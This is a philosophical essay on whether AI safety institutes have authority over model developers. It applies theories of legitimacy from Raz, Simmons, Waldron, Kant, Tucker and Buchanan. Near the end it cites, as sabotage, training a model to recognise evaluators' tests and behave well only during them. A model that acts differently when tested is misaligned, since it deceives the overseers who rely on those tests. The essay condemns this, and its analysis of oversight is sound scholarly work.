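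Estlund's objection barely weakens an AI safety institute's findings, but it seriously weakens any claim that its testers should decide how much risk to allow. If the testers report that a certain prompt makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the developer can enter the prompt and check, and no reasonable person could then go on doubting it. But plenty of reasonable people could doubt that anyone is an expert on how much danger the public should tolerate in return for faster medical research, let alone testers hired for their skill at getting around a model's safeguards.

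The economist Bryan Caplan has defended experts against Estlund. In *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he points out that majorities boss people around too. He suggests that if it is arrogant to do this because one knows better, it is even more arrogant to do it without knowing better. In a later reply, *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he adds that Estlund's requirement comes very close to a circular defence of democracy.

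Caplan's first point counts against anyone who thinks that numbers alone give authority, but Estlund doesn't think they do. If fairness were all that mattered, Estlund says, we could flip a coin instead of holding an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial, which uses evidence and cross-examination to reach the right verdict more often than chance would. Partly for that reason, a jailer has a duty to respect the verdict even when it is wrong.

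A developer might have a duty to obey an order to delay a model if it could answer the institute's evidence before a regulator and then appeal to a tribunal. That duty might hold even if the institute's test later proved unsound. The institute's finding alone would not create the duty, even if the test were perfect.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide which points of view qualify, and a believer in rule by experts can complain that Estlund has given the experts' critics a veto. Estlund replies that every theory needs such a standard, because otherwise a Nazi could veto any justification. That is true, but it doesn't show that his standard is right. The institute's defenders can avoid most of this dispute by dropping any claim to special wisdom about acceptable risk and relying on findings that others can check.

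### Raz's service conception

The philosopher Joseph Raz gave knowledge a larger role in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that an authority must serve the people it commands by helping them do what they already have reason to do, a view he called the service conception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out its three main theses and a condition that Raz added later. Each bears differently on the order to fix the flaw.

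Raz's dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The developer already has reason not to help strangers make a weapon, so an order based on that reason meets this standard. An order to wait so that a rival can launch first would fail, and so would one that a minister wanted because he disliked the model's politics. An order could cost the developer a fortune and still serve it in Raz's sense, because the developer has moral reasons as well as commercial ones.

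Under the normal justification thesis, the institute has authority over the developer if, over many cases, the developer would probably act better on the reasons that apply to it by treating the institute's orders as binding than by relying on its own judgement. Suppose a developer would release five dangerous models out of 100 if left to itself, but only two if it always obeyed the institute. Obeying would also cause a few needless delays. The developer would then have good reason to obey, even though the institute would sometimes be wrong. Nobody has real figures of this kind, because the institutes in Britain and the United States have never been able to give binding orders.

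According to the pre-emption thesis, an order replaces some of the developer's own reasons instead of being weighed against them. A developer ordered to delay a release by three weeks should not weigh the order against the $50 million the delay will cost or a rival's launch on Tuesday. If it reconsiders every order, it loses the benefit of an authority whose judgement is better than its own.

Some philosophers reply that it cannot be rational to ignore the facts of a case. Raz answers that people should make exceptions for clear mistakes but not go looking for others. A developer need not treat the institute's order as settling anything if the institute tested the wrong version of the model, but the developer should wait if it merely disagrees with the institute about a close call.

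The independence condition covers decisions that people should make for themselves even if they make them badly. For example, a man should choose his own friends, even though government psychologists might choose better ones for him. A company that sells a model to millions of people has little claim to decide its release date for itself, since most of the danger falls on others. A lone researcher who wants to publish a small model as part of her academic work has a somewhat better claim.

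In 2006 Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, as Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*. An institute that uses secret information about weapons could have trouble meeting this condition, because a developer shown only the verdict may have no reliable way to tell whether obeying will improve its decisions. It would help if an outside expert with a security clearance checked the tests.

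Kirby finds Raz's work inconsistent on whether people must also believe that an authority meets the conditions. If belief is required, a developer that sincerely doubts the institute has no duty to obey it. Otherwise, a developer may have a duty to obey a body that it sees no reason to trust. Both answers have problems, but the first would leave the law with little effect, because it would bind only the companies that accepted it.

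### When the developer knows more

The developer often knows more about its own model than the institute does, although the argument from expertise depends on the institute knowing better. The developer's engineers chose the training data, watched the model develop over months and can examine the weights, while the institute's testers may have had only two weeks of access through a chat window. But the institute also knows things that the developer doesn't. It can compare models from several companies, some of its staff know secrets about weapons, and its red team has found ways past safeguards that developers thought adequate.

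If expertise were enough for authority, a developer that knew more than the institute could overrule it, and could even give orders to its competitors. But few people would accept that OpenAI's engineers had a right to make Google delay launching a model because they had found a flaw that Google's staff had missed.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a similar objection to Raz with the example of a financial adviser. A client might do much better by following all her instructions, but he does not owe her obedience and she has no standing to demand it. Darwall concludes that authority depends on people being accountable to one another, not on expertise. According to *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (Peter, 2019), Raz accepted that expertise is not enough, but insisted that it matters when "mixed with other considerations", such as the need for coordination.

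Two such considerations could support an order even when the developer knows more. The first is bias. Raz, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, gives the danger of bias and the weakness of his own resolve as reasons to let someone else judge. A developer may fully understand a flaw and still launch because its investors are waiting. Surgeons generally avoid operating on their own children for much the same reason, although they know just as much about surgery when the patient is a relative.

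The second is coordination. Several developers might each be willing to delay only if the others did. Peter compares this to driving. Drivers all have a reason to keep to the same side of the road, but they can't act on it until somebody settles which side. A common standard for releases could solve the problem for developers, but an order to a single company would not, because its rivals could go ahead.

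Neither consideration shows that the *institute* should give the order. A regulator or a court may be just as free of commercial bias, and either could apply a common standard. Under Raz's theory, authority also depends on who is being directed and on what subject. The institute might have authority over a start-up with three safety engineers but not over a company with 300, or over one company on viruses but not on hacking. Parliament could hardly write such distinctions into law, and Raz doubted that states have all the authority they claim.

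Other critics think Raz's test leaves out something more basic. Thomas Christiano, a philosopher of democracy, imagines George, who opposes the Nazis but agrees to run one of their chemical-weapons factories because he is so incompetent that output will fall. George acts best on his own moral reasons by obeying the Nazis, so Raz's test seems to give them authority over him. One reply is that a body can have authority only within a system that is at least minimally just.

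*Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) denies that the normal justification thesis captures when a democratic authority is legitimate. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) argues similarly that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority. If these arguments are correct, an institute could have an excellent record of stopping dangerous models and still lack the right to stop them. It would also matter who gave the institute its power and whether they could take it back.

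### Findings and judgements

Peter takes a middle position. She argues that expertise can be a ground for authority where it exists, but that in politics it tends to run out quickly, and that being accountable to one another can then take its place. The order to the developer shows where expertise runs out, because it depends on at least five claims:

- The model gives dangerous advice when someone uses a certain technique.
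- A person without training could act on that advice.
- The developer's latest fix does not work.
- The remaining danger is too great to accept in return for an earlier release.
- The developer should bear the cost of waiting.

Testers can settle the first and third claims and make an informed estimate of the second. The last two are not really about the model. Suppose everyone agrees that releasing the model now carries a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 2,000 people, but would save five more lives through medical research than releasing it in three weeks. The expected number of deaths from an attack is two, so someone who simply adds up lives would release it now. Someone who thinks governments should take special care to prevent mass killing would wait, and someone who thinks it wrong to endanger people who have not agreed to the risk might also wait.

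Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, make a similar distinction about the values that developers build into AI systems. Making a system follow a set of norms is a technical problem, but choosing the norms is not, and reasonable people disagree about them. Steingrüber and Baum argue that this leaves a gap in the justification for any particular choice, which democratic procedures try to fill by giving the people affected a say.

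Steingrüber and Baum do not think that voting automatically fills the gap, because the rules of a vote also rest on values that someone might reject. Experts could instead use a formal method for deciding under moral uncertainty, such as giving each moral theory a weight and choosing the option that does best overall. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and being good at finding jailbreaks does not qualify a person to do that either. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, at least for some uses of AI.

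Findings cannot be fully separated from judgements, because testers have to decide how much evidence they need before they report a danger. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but causes testers to miss more real dangers, and which mistake is worse is partly a moral question. Ministers cannot answer it for every test, but they can tell the institute which mistake to worry about more, and the institute can report how its result would change under a stricter or looser standard.

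### Power on loan

If experts have no authority of their own, a democratic government may still be able to lend them some. Christiano defends a version of this in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), in which citizens choose society's aims and politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens might decide that nobody should be able to get serious help with a biological weapon from a chatbot, and leave the institute to work out how to test chatbots for this. The institute's power would then come from the citizens' decision, much as a builder may knock down a wall because the owner asked for a bigger kitchen.

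Citizens who can't follow the tests also can't easily tell whether the experts are pursuing the aims they were given. Christiano argues in later work that overlapping understanding partly solves this problem. A virologist can explain a result to a civil servant with a biology degree, who can explain it to a minister, who can explain it to voters. Nobody needs to understand everything, as long as each person can catch a bad mistake by the person next to them in the chain. Disagreement among experts also helps, because rivals have a reason to expose one another's errors. These checks work less well in AI than in economics, because many of the people who could check the institute's work are employees of the developers and much of the evidence is secret.

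In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit, who writes in the republican tradition, argues that people are unfree when someone has the power to interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never uses it. He accepts officials' power only if something forces them to consider the interests of the people affected. Elections help to do this, but a majority can ignore a minority, so he argues that people must also be able to contest particular decisions before an impartial body.

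In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that some decisions are better kept out of politicians' direct control. Politicians who draw electoral districts, for example, have an obvious interest in the result. A minister who has just announced a developer's new data centre in his constituency might be equally badly placed to decide whether the developer's model is safe to launch.

On Pettit's view, the developer must be able to see the case against it and challenge the order. This is especially useful for foreign companies. Most of an American developer's staff cannot vote in Britain, so they cannot help vote out the minister who set the limit, but the company can appeal to a tribunal.

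The people whom the model might harm have an equal claim to contest a decision to *allow* the launch, and most current proposals give them no way to do so. A hospital or a group of virologists could challenge the decision on their behalf, but only if it knew what the tests had found. British courts already use security-cleared lawyers, called special advocates, in some cases with secret evidence. A special advocate could represent the public here, though people may not have much confidence in an argument they are not allowed to hear.

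### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has examined in more detail when a democracy should hand power to officials whom voters cannot remove. He denies that expertise is reason enough. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that experts could publish their advice and leave politicians to decide. Britain's institute works with ministers in roughly this way now, although it doesn't publish everything.

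Tucker thinks the best reason for independence is that politicians find it hard to keep certain promises. A government may sincerely promise low inflation and then want a boom before an election. An independent central bank makes the promise believable, because its officials stake their reputations on keeping it. A minister could similarly promise to stop any dangerous model and then relent when the developer threatened to leave the country.

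But governments struggle to keep promises in almost every field, so this reason alone would justify handing nearly everything to independent agencies. Tucker therefore adds conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints from his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. A wide public debate should come first, and then seven conditions must hold. The table applies these conditions to an imaginary British institute, independent of ministers, that could delay the release of any model that would substantially help untrained people make a biological weapon.

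| Tucker's condition | Would the institute meet it? |
|---|---|
| The goal can be specified | Yes, for this goal. "Make AI safe" would fail |
| Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost | Partly. Almost everyone wants to prevent such attacks, but people disagree about how much delay is worth it |
| Politicians have trouble committing to a settled policy | Probably. Ministers want investment and good relations with developers |
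| The tools should work, and there are experts outside the agency | Doubtful. A delay works only while the developer controls the weights, and tests can miss dangers. Outside experts exist, but many work for developers |
| The agency makes no big choices about values, distribution or political power | Only if Parliament or ministers define "substantial help" |
| The legislature can oversee the agency and the policy | Partly. Committees can question the director, but much of the evidence is secret |
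| Public esteem can help keep officials to the goal | Probably, unless they care more about their next job at a developer |

The second condition is harder to apply than it looks. Tucker thinks most people want financial stability but are divided on environmental policy. But while people easily agree that a financial crisis is bad, they disagree much more about how much lending they would give up to avoid one, just as they disagree about how long to delay a useful model. For banking, Tucker argues in the slides for *Unelected Power* (2018) that politicians should decide or approve how resilient the system has to be, and the agency should then deliver it. The equivalent for AI would be a limit that Parliament had debated. Without one, the institute would be making the value judgement itself, and so would fail the fifth condition as well.

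The fourth condition is the biggest obstacle at present. Central banks have decades of evidence about what happens when they raise interest rates, but nobody has comparable evidence about delaying models. A government could reasonably start with a temporary power and ask Parliament to renew it once it had some experience to judge.

An institute that failed the checklist could still have the power to delay a release, because Tucker's conditions apply to agencies that politicians cannot direct from day to day. Where a policy cannot meet those conditions, he thinks it is sensible to keep that policy under political control. A minister could sign the order on the institute's advice, and voters could blame the minister. But the minister might give way to the developer, which is why independence was attractive.

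A power to inspect would be easier to justify than a power to block a launch. Demanding access to a model involves fewer choices about values, and an institute can usually correct a mistake without much harm. There is also some reason to protect this power from ministers, who may prefer not to look for a danger they would then have to deal with.

Tucker also sets rules for designing an independent agency. Decisions should be made by majority vote of a committee whose members have one vote each and serve long, staggered terms, and no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion. The people who decide individual cases should be somewhat separate from those who write the rules, which answers part of the worry about a body that both investigates and judges.

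The agency's penalties should not include ruinous fines. The FRONTIER Act would allow fines of $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order, which could total $900 million over 90 days. Google could pay that, but it might put a smaller developer out of business.

If an agency has several goals, the law should rank them. America's institute is supposed to find dangers and to protect American companies from foreign rules, and neither goal obviously comes first. As long as the institute answers to the commerce secretary, voters can at least hold an administration responsible for how it balances the two. If Congress made the institute independent without ranking its goals, the director would choose between safety and industry on everyone's behalf.

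Secrecy is a more serious problem for any independent institute. Tucker complains that bank supervisors insist they cannot publish the condition of individual banks, so legislators cannot judge the supervisors' work until a bank has failed. He calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. An AI safety institute that never published its findings would be open to the same complaint. Instead, the institute could publish most findings after the developer had fixed the flaws, and show the rest to a parliamentary committee in private. Legislators could then find out whether the institute had missed something before anyone died as a result.

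Christiano, Pettit and Tucker all explain how a democratic state can use experts without letting them rule. But a state can delegate only the authority it has, and philosophers such as A. John Simmons doubt that being just and useful is enough to give a state the right to command everyone in its territory.

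## Whether a just institution may enforce its demands

An AI safety institute might test every developer's models by the same methods, keep developers' secrets and prevent much harm, and still have no right to make anyone take part. People accept this about private bodies such as charities. Most people think government bodies are different, but philosophers have found it hard to explain why.

### Rawls's duty and Simmons's Institute

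John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that everyone has a natural duty of justice to "support and to comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us" (quoted in Waldron 1993, *Special Ties and Natural Duties*). People owe natural duties to everyone, whereas special obligations come from particular relationships or promises (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Special Obligations*). A natural duty therefore binds people even if they have never agreed to it.

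If Rawls is right, a developer would have to comply with a just testing law whether or not it had wanted one. Rawls adds that people should help to set up just institutions that do not yet exist, as long as this doesn't burden them too much. On this view, a developer that believed a compulsory scheme would be just and not too burdensome could hardly justify lobbying against it.

The problem is the words "apply to us". Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, tests them with an imaginary organisation (Waldron quotes the passage). Some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates philosophers' papers, creates jobs for them and pays them special unemployment benefits. Philosophers' dues fund this work, and the Institute distributes the benefits exactly as justice requires. It then decides to expand eastward, and Simmons receives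 a letter asking him to pay dues.

The Institute applies to him in a weak sense, since it is for philosophers and he is one. He may benefit from it one day. But he has never joined it, held office in it or accepted anything from it, and he concludes that he owes it nothing. "People cannot simply force institutions on me, no matter how just," he writes.

If an institution applies to everyone it claims to cover, any well-run group can create duties for strangers by writing to them. Waldron points out that rebels could do the same by appointing "officials" and passing "laws" for a country they hope to take over. If an institution applies only to people who have joined or accepted benefits, their duties come from consent or fairness, and Rawls's natural duty adds nothing.

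A voluntary AI safety institute is in some ways like the Montana institute in Simmons's example. Officials founded it, decided which companies it would deal with, and wrote to them asking for access. Unlike the Montana institute, it charges no dues, and the British institute does not claim that anyone has a duty to answer its letters. But people who think developers already have a duty to submit to such an institute, simply because its work is good, need to answer Simmons's objection.

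### What Simmons thinks is missing

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, bases a general theory on the distinction between an institution that is worth having and one that has a right to rule. He defines the right to rule as having three parts: the institution may impose binding duties on people and enforce them by coercion, nobody else may do so, and those people have a duty to obey.

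Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable, cheap and well worth having, but it still has no right to sign up someone who doesn't want a policy and send her the bill. Simmons calls a judgement about an institution's general merits "generic" and a judgement about its history with a particular person "transactional". In his view, only a transactional judgement can show that the institution has a right to rule that person.

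An institute's record of finding jailbreaks, however impressive, doesn't show that it has a right to command developers. Voluntary testing agreements can show this, but they bind only the companies that signed, and only to what they agreed to.

Developers probably do not owe an institute obedience in return for its free advice. Simmons argued in his 1979 book that debts of gratitude arise only under narrow conditions. The benefactor must have made a special effort and acted intentionally, voluntarily and for reasons other than self-interest. If a man walking past an alley happens to frighten off a mugger, the victim owes him nothing. An institute does make an effort, but it tests models to protect the public, and the help to the company is largely a by-product. Even a real debt of gratitude is vague. It might require the developer to return the favour some day, but hardly to obey the institute's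 next demand.

Simmons thinks that no existing state has the right to rule even a majority of its subjects, because so few of them have freely consented. His argument also counts against regulators, but less when they regulate companies than when they regulate citizens, because it starts from the natural freedom of persons. A developer's founders chose to register a company, and in return the state limits their liability for its debts and enforces its contracts. They also knew that company law changes. Their choice looks like the kind of consent that Simmons asks for, although he was writing about individuals and might say that accepting company law in 2015 is not the same as accepting an AI statute passed ten years later. A researcher who trains a small model at home has not consented in this way, so the argument is not weakened in their case.

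Simmons also allows that a government with no right to rule may do what anyone would be justified in doing. Even the Third Reich, he says, was justified in prohibiting rape and punishing rapists. By the same reasoning, officials of such a government would be justified in stopping an employee from posting working instructions for making a weapon, because a bystander would be too.

This exception fits emergency orders better than inspections. A bystander may stop a man about to light a fuse, but she may not routinely search her neighbours' cellars in case one has a bomb. Paul Tucker's conditions for delegating power made inspections seem easier to defend than orders, but for Simmons routine inspections are harder to defend because they cover companies that have done nothing dangerous.

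Fives, in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, replies that Simmons himself recognises many kinds of moral reasons, so authority may have several grounds, including distributive justice. Fives also points out that people can bind themselves by consent to an unjust regime and still have good reason to break their word. If other reasons can override consent, it is less obvious that only consent can ground authority.

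### Waldron's insiders and outsiders

Waldron tries to defend Rawls's duty without returning to consent. He begins with a father called Hobbes who decides to divide a cake equally among his five children. Calvin, a boy watching over the fence, says he should have an equal share too. Hobbes answers that his principle covers only his own children. Calvin could call that arbitrary, but his case would be weak if his own parents had just served him cake, or if every family in the street fed its own children.

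Waldron calls a principle of this kind range-limited, meaning that it deals with only some people's claims. A New Zealand tax law, for example, shares burdens among people in New Zealand, and can be just even though it does not cover the French. Such limits need a defence, because a rich country could use them to ignore a poor one. Waldron takes his defence from Immanuel Kant, who thought people who cannot avoid living side by side must accept common laws, since otherwise they will fight over the same things even if they all mean well. Neighbours have the most urgent conflicts, so they have to settle theirs first.

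To put such a principle into effect, an institution has to make three demands:

1. The people whom the principle covers must do what it requires.
2. The same people must accept the institution's supervision, including its officials' rulings when they disagree about what the principle means.
3. Everyone, including outsiders, must refrain from undermining the institution's work.

The first two demands bind only insiders, the people whose claims the institution exists to settle. Waldron defends the third with a case from 1985, when French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed a man. Officials in Paris then obstructed the New Zealand police, and many people believe they urged their agents to lie in court. Murder would be wrong even without a legal system, but the obstruction was wrong for a different reason. That reason cannot be consent, because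 the officials had never agreed to support New Zealand's courts. They also had not benefited from those courts in any obvious way. Waldron concludes that everyone, wherever they are, has a duty not to undermine just institutions.

The second demand matters most to a developer. Suppose a law forbids releasing models that give substantial help with biological weapons, and a developer and the institute disagree about whether a model does so. If the developer is an insider, it has to accept an authorised official's ruling, subject to whatever appeals the law provides. It would not have to accept the same conclusion from an outside expert.

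Waldron argues that a just institution must also be effective, because nobody has a duty to support one that is bound to fail. An institution becomes effective partly because people comply with it, so each person needs some assurance that enough others will too. A testing law that bound three of the six leading developers, while the others moved abroad, might not meet this condition even if its terms were fair.

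Waldron's last test is legitimacy, which he defines more narrowly than Simmons does. An organisation is legitimate if there is good reason to recognise it, rather than a rival, as the body that deals with a given set of claims. Two just bodies may make incompatible demands, as rival traffic codes would. Waldron thinks the body that is already dominant will usually be the obvious choice. If there is a real contest, popular support can settle it. Majority support can do so even for people who disagree, because it only identifies the institution, and their obligation to it comes from the natural duty.

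Waldron answers the letter from Montana by distinguishing between an institution that operates justly and one that does something justice requires. The Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers operates justly, but justice does not require anyone to give philosophers special unemployment benefits. Suppose instead that the people in Montana had founded an institute for the homeless, that justice required more help for the homeless, and that no other body was providing it. Waldron thinks we might then have a duty to send a cheque. He admits that this is uncomfortable, and suspects that some of the discomfort comes from bad faith about justice.

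Preventing mass killing looks much more like housing the homeless than like helping philosophers. Waldron's theory might therefore give developers a duty to cooperate with an effective voluntary institute that has no rival, even before Parliament passes a law. This would not let the institute's staff force their way in, because a duty to support a body does not by itself give that body a right to compel the support.

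Simmons thinks Waldron's side assumes what it has to prove. People can promote justice in other ways, such as by speaking out or giving money, and a state can protect its willing members without enrolling everybody. Its courts and police will survive if a few hermits opt out. This is a good argument for letting hermits opt out but a poor one for letting frontier developers do so, because there are only a handful of them and the one that refuses may have the most dangerous model. A testing scheme without that company would then miss that model.

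### The Kantian answer

Kant's followers think both sides consider the use of force too late in the argument. In *Authority and Coercion*, Ripstein (2004) complains that philosophers usually work out what people ought to do and only then ask whether someone may force them to do it. A duty almost never implies a permission to enforce it, since hardly anyone thinks people may force one another to do whatever they ought to do. Ripstein accepts that this is the gap Simmons found, and avoids it by starting with how people may force one another to behave.

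On this view, freedom means independence from other people's choices. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if he gets everything he wants, because he gets it at the master's discretion. Coercion is whatever interferes with a person's ability to set her own purposes, so it includes much more than punishment. Someone who rummages through a house while the owner is away coerces him in this sense, even if she breaks nothing, because she uses his things for purposes he does not share. Some coercion is proper. For example, a creditor may compel a debtor to pay, which is part of what it means to be owed money.

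An institute's tester who copied a developer's weights without permission would be in the position of the woman in the house. Her good intentions would not justify the copying, because the objection is to a private person deciding how others may use what is theirs. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, calls this the problem of unilateral choice. Law raises the same problem, because particular people must choose how to write it, apply it to cases and enforce it. Kant's solution is that they must act for the public, under rules that bind everyone in the same way, so that an official who acts within her office is not simply imposing her own will.

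The solution covers only what officials do in their official role. A minister who blocks a model because he dislikes its politics is acting outside that role, and his order has no more authority than a private threat. An institute would need a public mandate to acquire the right to enforce, however wise or well equipped it was. A statute could give it that mandate, and could presumably give one to a licensed auditor too, though an auditor paid by the company it inspects would have trouble showing that it acted for the public.

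The Kantian argument also counts against developers. A company that decides how much risk strangers should bear is making a unilateral choice about their lives. This weakens Simmons's comparison with the unwilling insurance customer, because declining a policy leaves everyone else as they were, while launching a dangerous model puts others at risk.

The developer might protest that it isn't imposing its will on anyone, because it is launching on evidence that the model is safe and would accept the same evidence from anybody. *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant’s Argument for Rule by Law* (2021) discusses a similar objection, that people can act on their own judgement without claiming that it counts because it is theirs. A Kantian can reply that the institute's testers are just as sincere. When two parties disagree in good faith about who may endanger whom, neither can settle the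 matter for the other merely by being sure. This is a strong argument for having a common judge, but a weaker one for thinking that every existing government is fit to be that judge. Simmons would add that a company can respect other people's rights without joining anything, provided that it really does respect them.

### Enforcing without a right to be obeyed

The discussion so far has mostly treated the right to enforce and the right to be obeyed together, but an institution could have one without the other. *The Idea of a Legitimate State* describes a traditional account that explains a state's legitimacy by its subjects' obligation to obey. Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, separates the right to make law and coerce people to follow it from the further right to their obedience, but notes that the dominant view among philosophers includes both.

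The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld supplied the vocabulary for pulling them apart in 1913. He noticed that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things, each with its own consequence for the person on the other side:

- A claim goes with someone else's duty. If the institute has a claim to see a model, the developer has a duty to show it.
- A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. If a tester is at liberty to probe a public chatbot, the developer has no claim that she stop, but it need not help her either.
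- A power is the ability to change what people may or must do. When a regulator signs a valid order, a launch that was lawful becomes unlawful. The developer has a liability, which in this sense means only that someone can change its position.
- An immunity is protection against such changes. British developers now have an immunity against the institute, which cannot alter their legal duties by writing to them.

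Hohfeld analysed law, but philosophers also use his terms for moral rights. On Simmons's definition, a legitimate state has a power to impose duties, a liberty to coerce and a claim to obedience. Other writers include only some of these in their definitions.

Robert Ladenson argues in *In Defense of a Hobbesian Conception of Law* (1980) that the right to rule is a "justification right", which makes it permissible for a government to coerce people. In a passage that Simmons quotes, he writes that this right "by itself implies nothing" about a duty to comply. Similarly, a woman who hits an attacker in self-defence is justified, but her right to hit him doesn't mean that he has to stand still.

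This theory is attractively modest, but it lets inspectors coerce developers who owe them no obedience. Inspectors would do no wrong by seizing a developer's servers. Nor would the developer wrong the inspectors by moving the weights abroad the night before the seizure, although it might well wrong the people whom the model endangers. Raz objected that someone who locks up a person with a dangerous infection may be justified without having any authority over him.

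Allen Buchanan gives a fuller account of legitimacy in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002). He calls a body legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power, that is, in trying to be supreme in making, applying and enforcing laws in some area. To be legitimate, it must do a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under its power, respect those rights in how it does so, and not have seized power from a legitimate government. Where democracy is possible, it must also be democratic, because otherwise some people would rule over their equals.

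Buchanan reserves "authority" for a body that is also owed obedience, and he thinks philosophers have worried about it too much. Hardly any government could show that all its citizens owe it obedience, yet some governments are plainly justified in enforcing their laws and others are not. Citizens can also have excellent reasons to comply without owing anything to officials. For example, a developer owes it to the people who might die not to help strangers build a weapon, whether or not it owes the regulator anything.

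In *Legitimacy without the Duty to Obey* (2010), Arthur Applbaum argues that a legitimate government has the power to change people's legal position and wrongs nobody when it enforces the change. This power makes people subject to the change (a "liability"), but it doesn't automatically give them a moral duty to obey.

Suppose Josh Gottheimer's bill, which would have the National Security Agency review models, became law, and a developer refused on grounds of conscience to give a spy agency a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. On the traditional account, if the government is legitimate, the refusal breaks a duty, though a strong enough reason might outweigh that duty. On Applbaum's account, the developer may have had no moral duty to comply, but it would still have no grounds to complain if it were fined.

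Even if a developer has no moral duty to obey a valid order, the order differs from a threat because it also changes what other people should do. A cloud company hosting the model would have to treat it as banned, courts would refuse to enforce contracts to supply it, and the developer would have to argue its case before a judge. Applbaum's theory seems to describe regulators better than Ladenson's, although it leaves open how often a developer could be right to refuse.

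### Institutions without an army

Most of these theories are about states, but *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane, is about international bodies such as the World Trade Organization. The WTO makes rules and attaches consequences to breaking them, but it has no police, and the people affected cannot vote it out. Buchanan and Keohane thought it would be unreasonable to demand that such a body be as democratic as a good state, but too lenient to accept it as legitimate merely because governments had signed a treaty.

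They proposed a mixed standard. Democratic governments should continue to consent to the institution. It should not persistently violate basic human rights, it should provide benefits that its members could not otherwise get, and it should act according to its own stated goals and procedures. The more fully it meets these last three conditions, the stronger its claim to issue rules. It must also give outsiders enough usable information to judge whether it meets them, and there must be some way to challenge and revise its aims. An institution that does all this has a right to issue its rules, and others have a reason to respect them even when they disagree with a particular rule, though this reason falls well short of a duty to obey.

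The standard would suit the body that might one day check developers under Andy Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact. Some G20 governments are not democratic. Their consent might make the compact much more effective by bringing more developers under it, but on this account it would add little legitimacy, because those governments do not answer to the people they sign for. A compact that promised independent checks and then let companies choose the tests would fail on integrity. An international body that published as little as Britain's institute does would also give outsiders little basis for judging it.

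### What a developer owes

The table applies each theory to three bodies. The first is a voluntary institute like Britain's today. The second has legal powers over a developer in its own country, under a statute passed by a democratic parliament and reviewed by courts. The third makes demands of a developer based abroad under the same statute. None of these writers discusses AI institutes, so the verdicts are inferences from their theories.

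| | Voluntary institute | Statutory institute, domestic developer | Statutory institute, foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons | May hold developers to what they have agreed | May command only those that have consented or dealt with the state in some other binding way | Usually no right to command, unless the developer chose to do business there |
| Waldron | Developers must not undermine it, and may have to support it | Developers must accept its rulings if it is just, effective and legitimate | Developers must not undermine it, and must accept rulings on their business in the country |
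| Ripstein's Kant | May ask but not force | May enforce within its mandate | May enforce for conduct in the country, but needs a shared public body for conduct elsewhere |
| Ladenson | No right to coerce | May coerce, but no duty to obey follows | Doubtful, since the developer's staff never accepted its power |
| Buchanan | Wields no political power, so has nothing to justify | May enforce if the state protects basic rights and is democratic | Hard to justify unless it also protects the rights of those it coerces |
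| Applbaum | Cannot change anyone's duties | Can change the developer's legal duties and penalise breaches | Can do so only as far as its legitimate power extends |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Not designed for this case | Not designed for this case | Stronger if the developer's own democratic government has agreed |

A developer dealing with a voluntary institute should keep its promises. If it agreed to supply a model with the safeguards switched off, it should not quietly supply a different one. It also has a duty not to sabotage the institute's work, for example by training a model to recognise the institute's tests and behave well only during them. Declining a test is not sabotage. If the institute sends convincing evidence of a dangerous flaw, the developer has a duty to act on it. It owes that duty to the people at risk, whoever provides the evidence.

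In the second case, the institute may use force under every theory except Simmons's if the state and the statute are sound, and possibly under his too, if registering a company counts as consent. The theories differ over what the developer does wrong by refusing. Waldron and the Kantians would say it has put its own judgement in place of the law's. Ladenson and Applbaum would want to know more about its reasons. But a developer that refuses openly, appeals and pays its fine if it loses is in a much better moral position than one that hides its test records, because concealment prevents the law from working at all. A developer should therefore normally hand over the model and argue afterwards.

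A foreign developer's duties depend heavily on what it does in the country. Waldron notes that a New Zealander visiting France must obey French law, and that a French company doing business in New Zealand must accept a just decision by whichever court hears the case. A Californian developer that sells a model to British customers is in a similar position. It chose to enter the British market and can leave. How far British law could reach it is a separate question of jurisdiction.

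A developer that offers nothing in Britain is an outsider. It need not accept the institute's supervision, but it should not lie to British investigators or help people in Britain get round a ban. Foreign governments have similar duties. In *The Asymmetry of Legitimacy*, van der Vossen (2012) argues that a legitimate state's right against outside interference extends even to some things it may not do to its own subjects. So a foreign government might have to leave a British testing scheme alone even where Britain had overstepped its rights over a British developer. It is harder to say whether the White House broke such a duty in September, when it reportedly asked American companies to hold models back from British testers. Withdrawing help is not the same as sabotage, though Waldron suggests that withdrawing cooperation may be a failure of reciprocity when the other side has previously cooperated.

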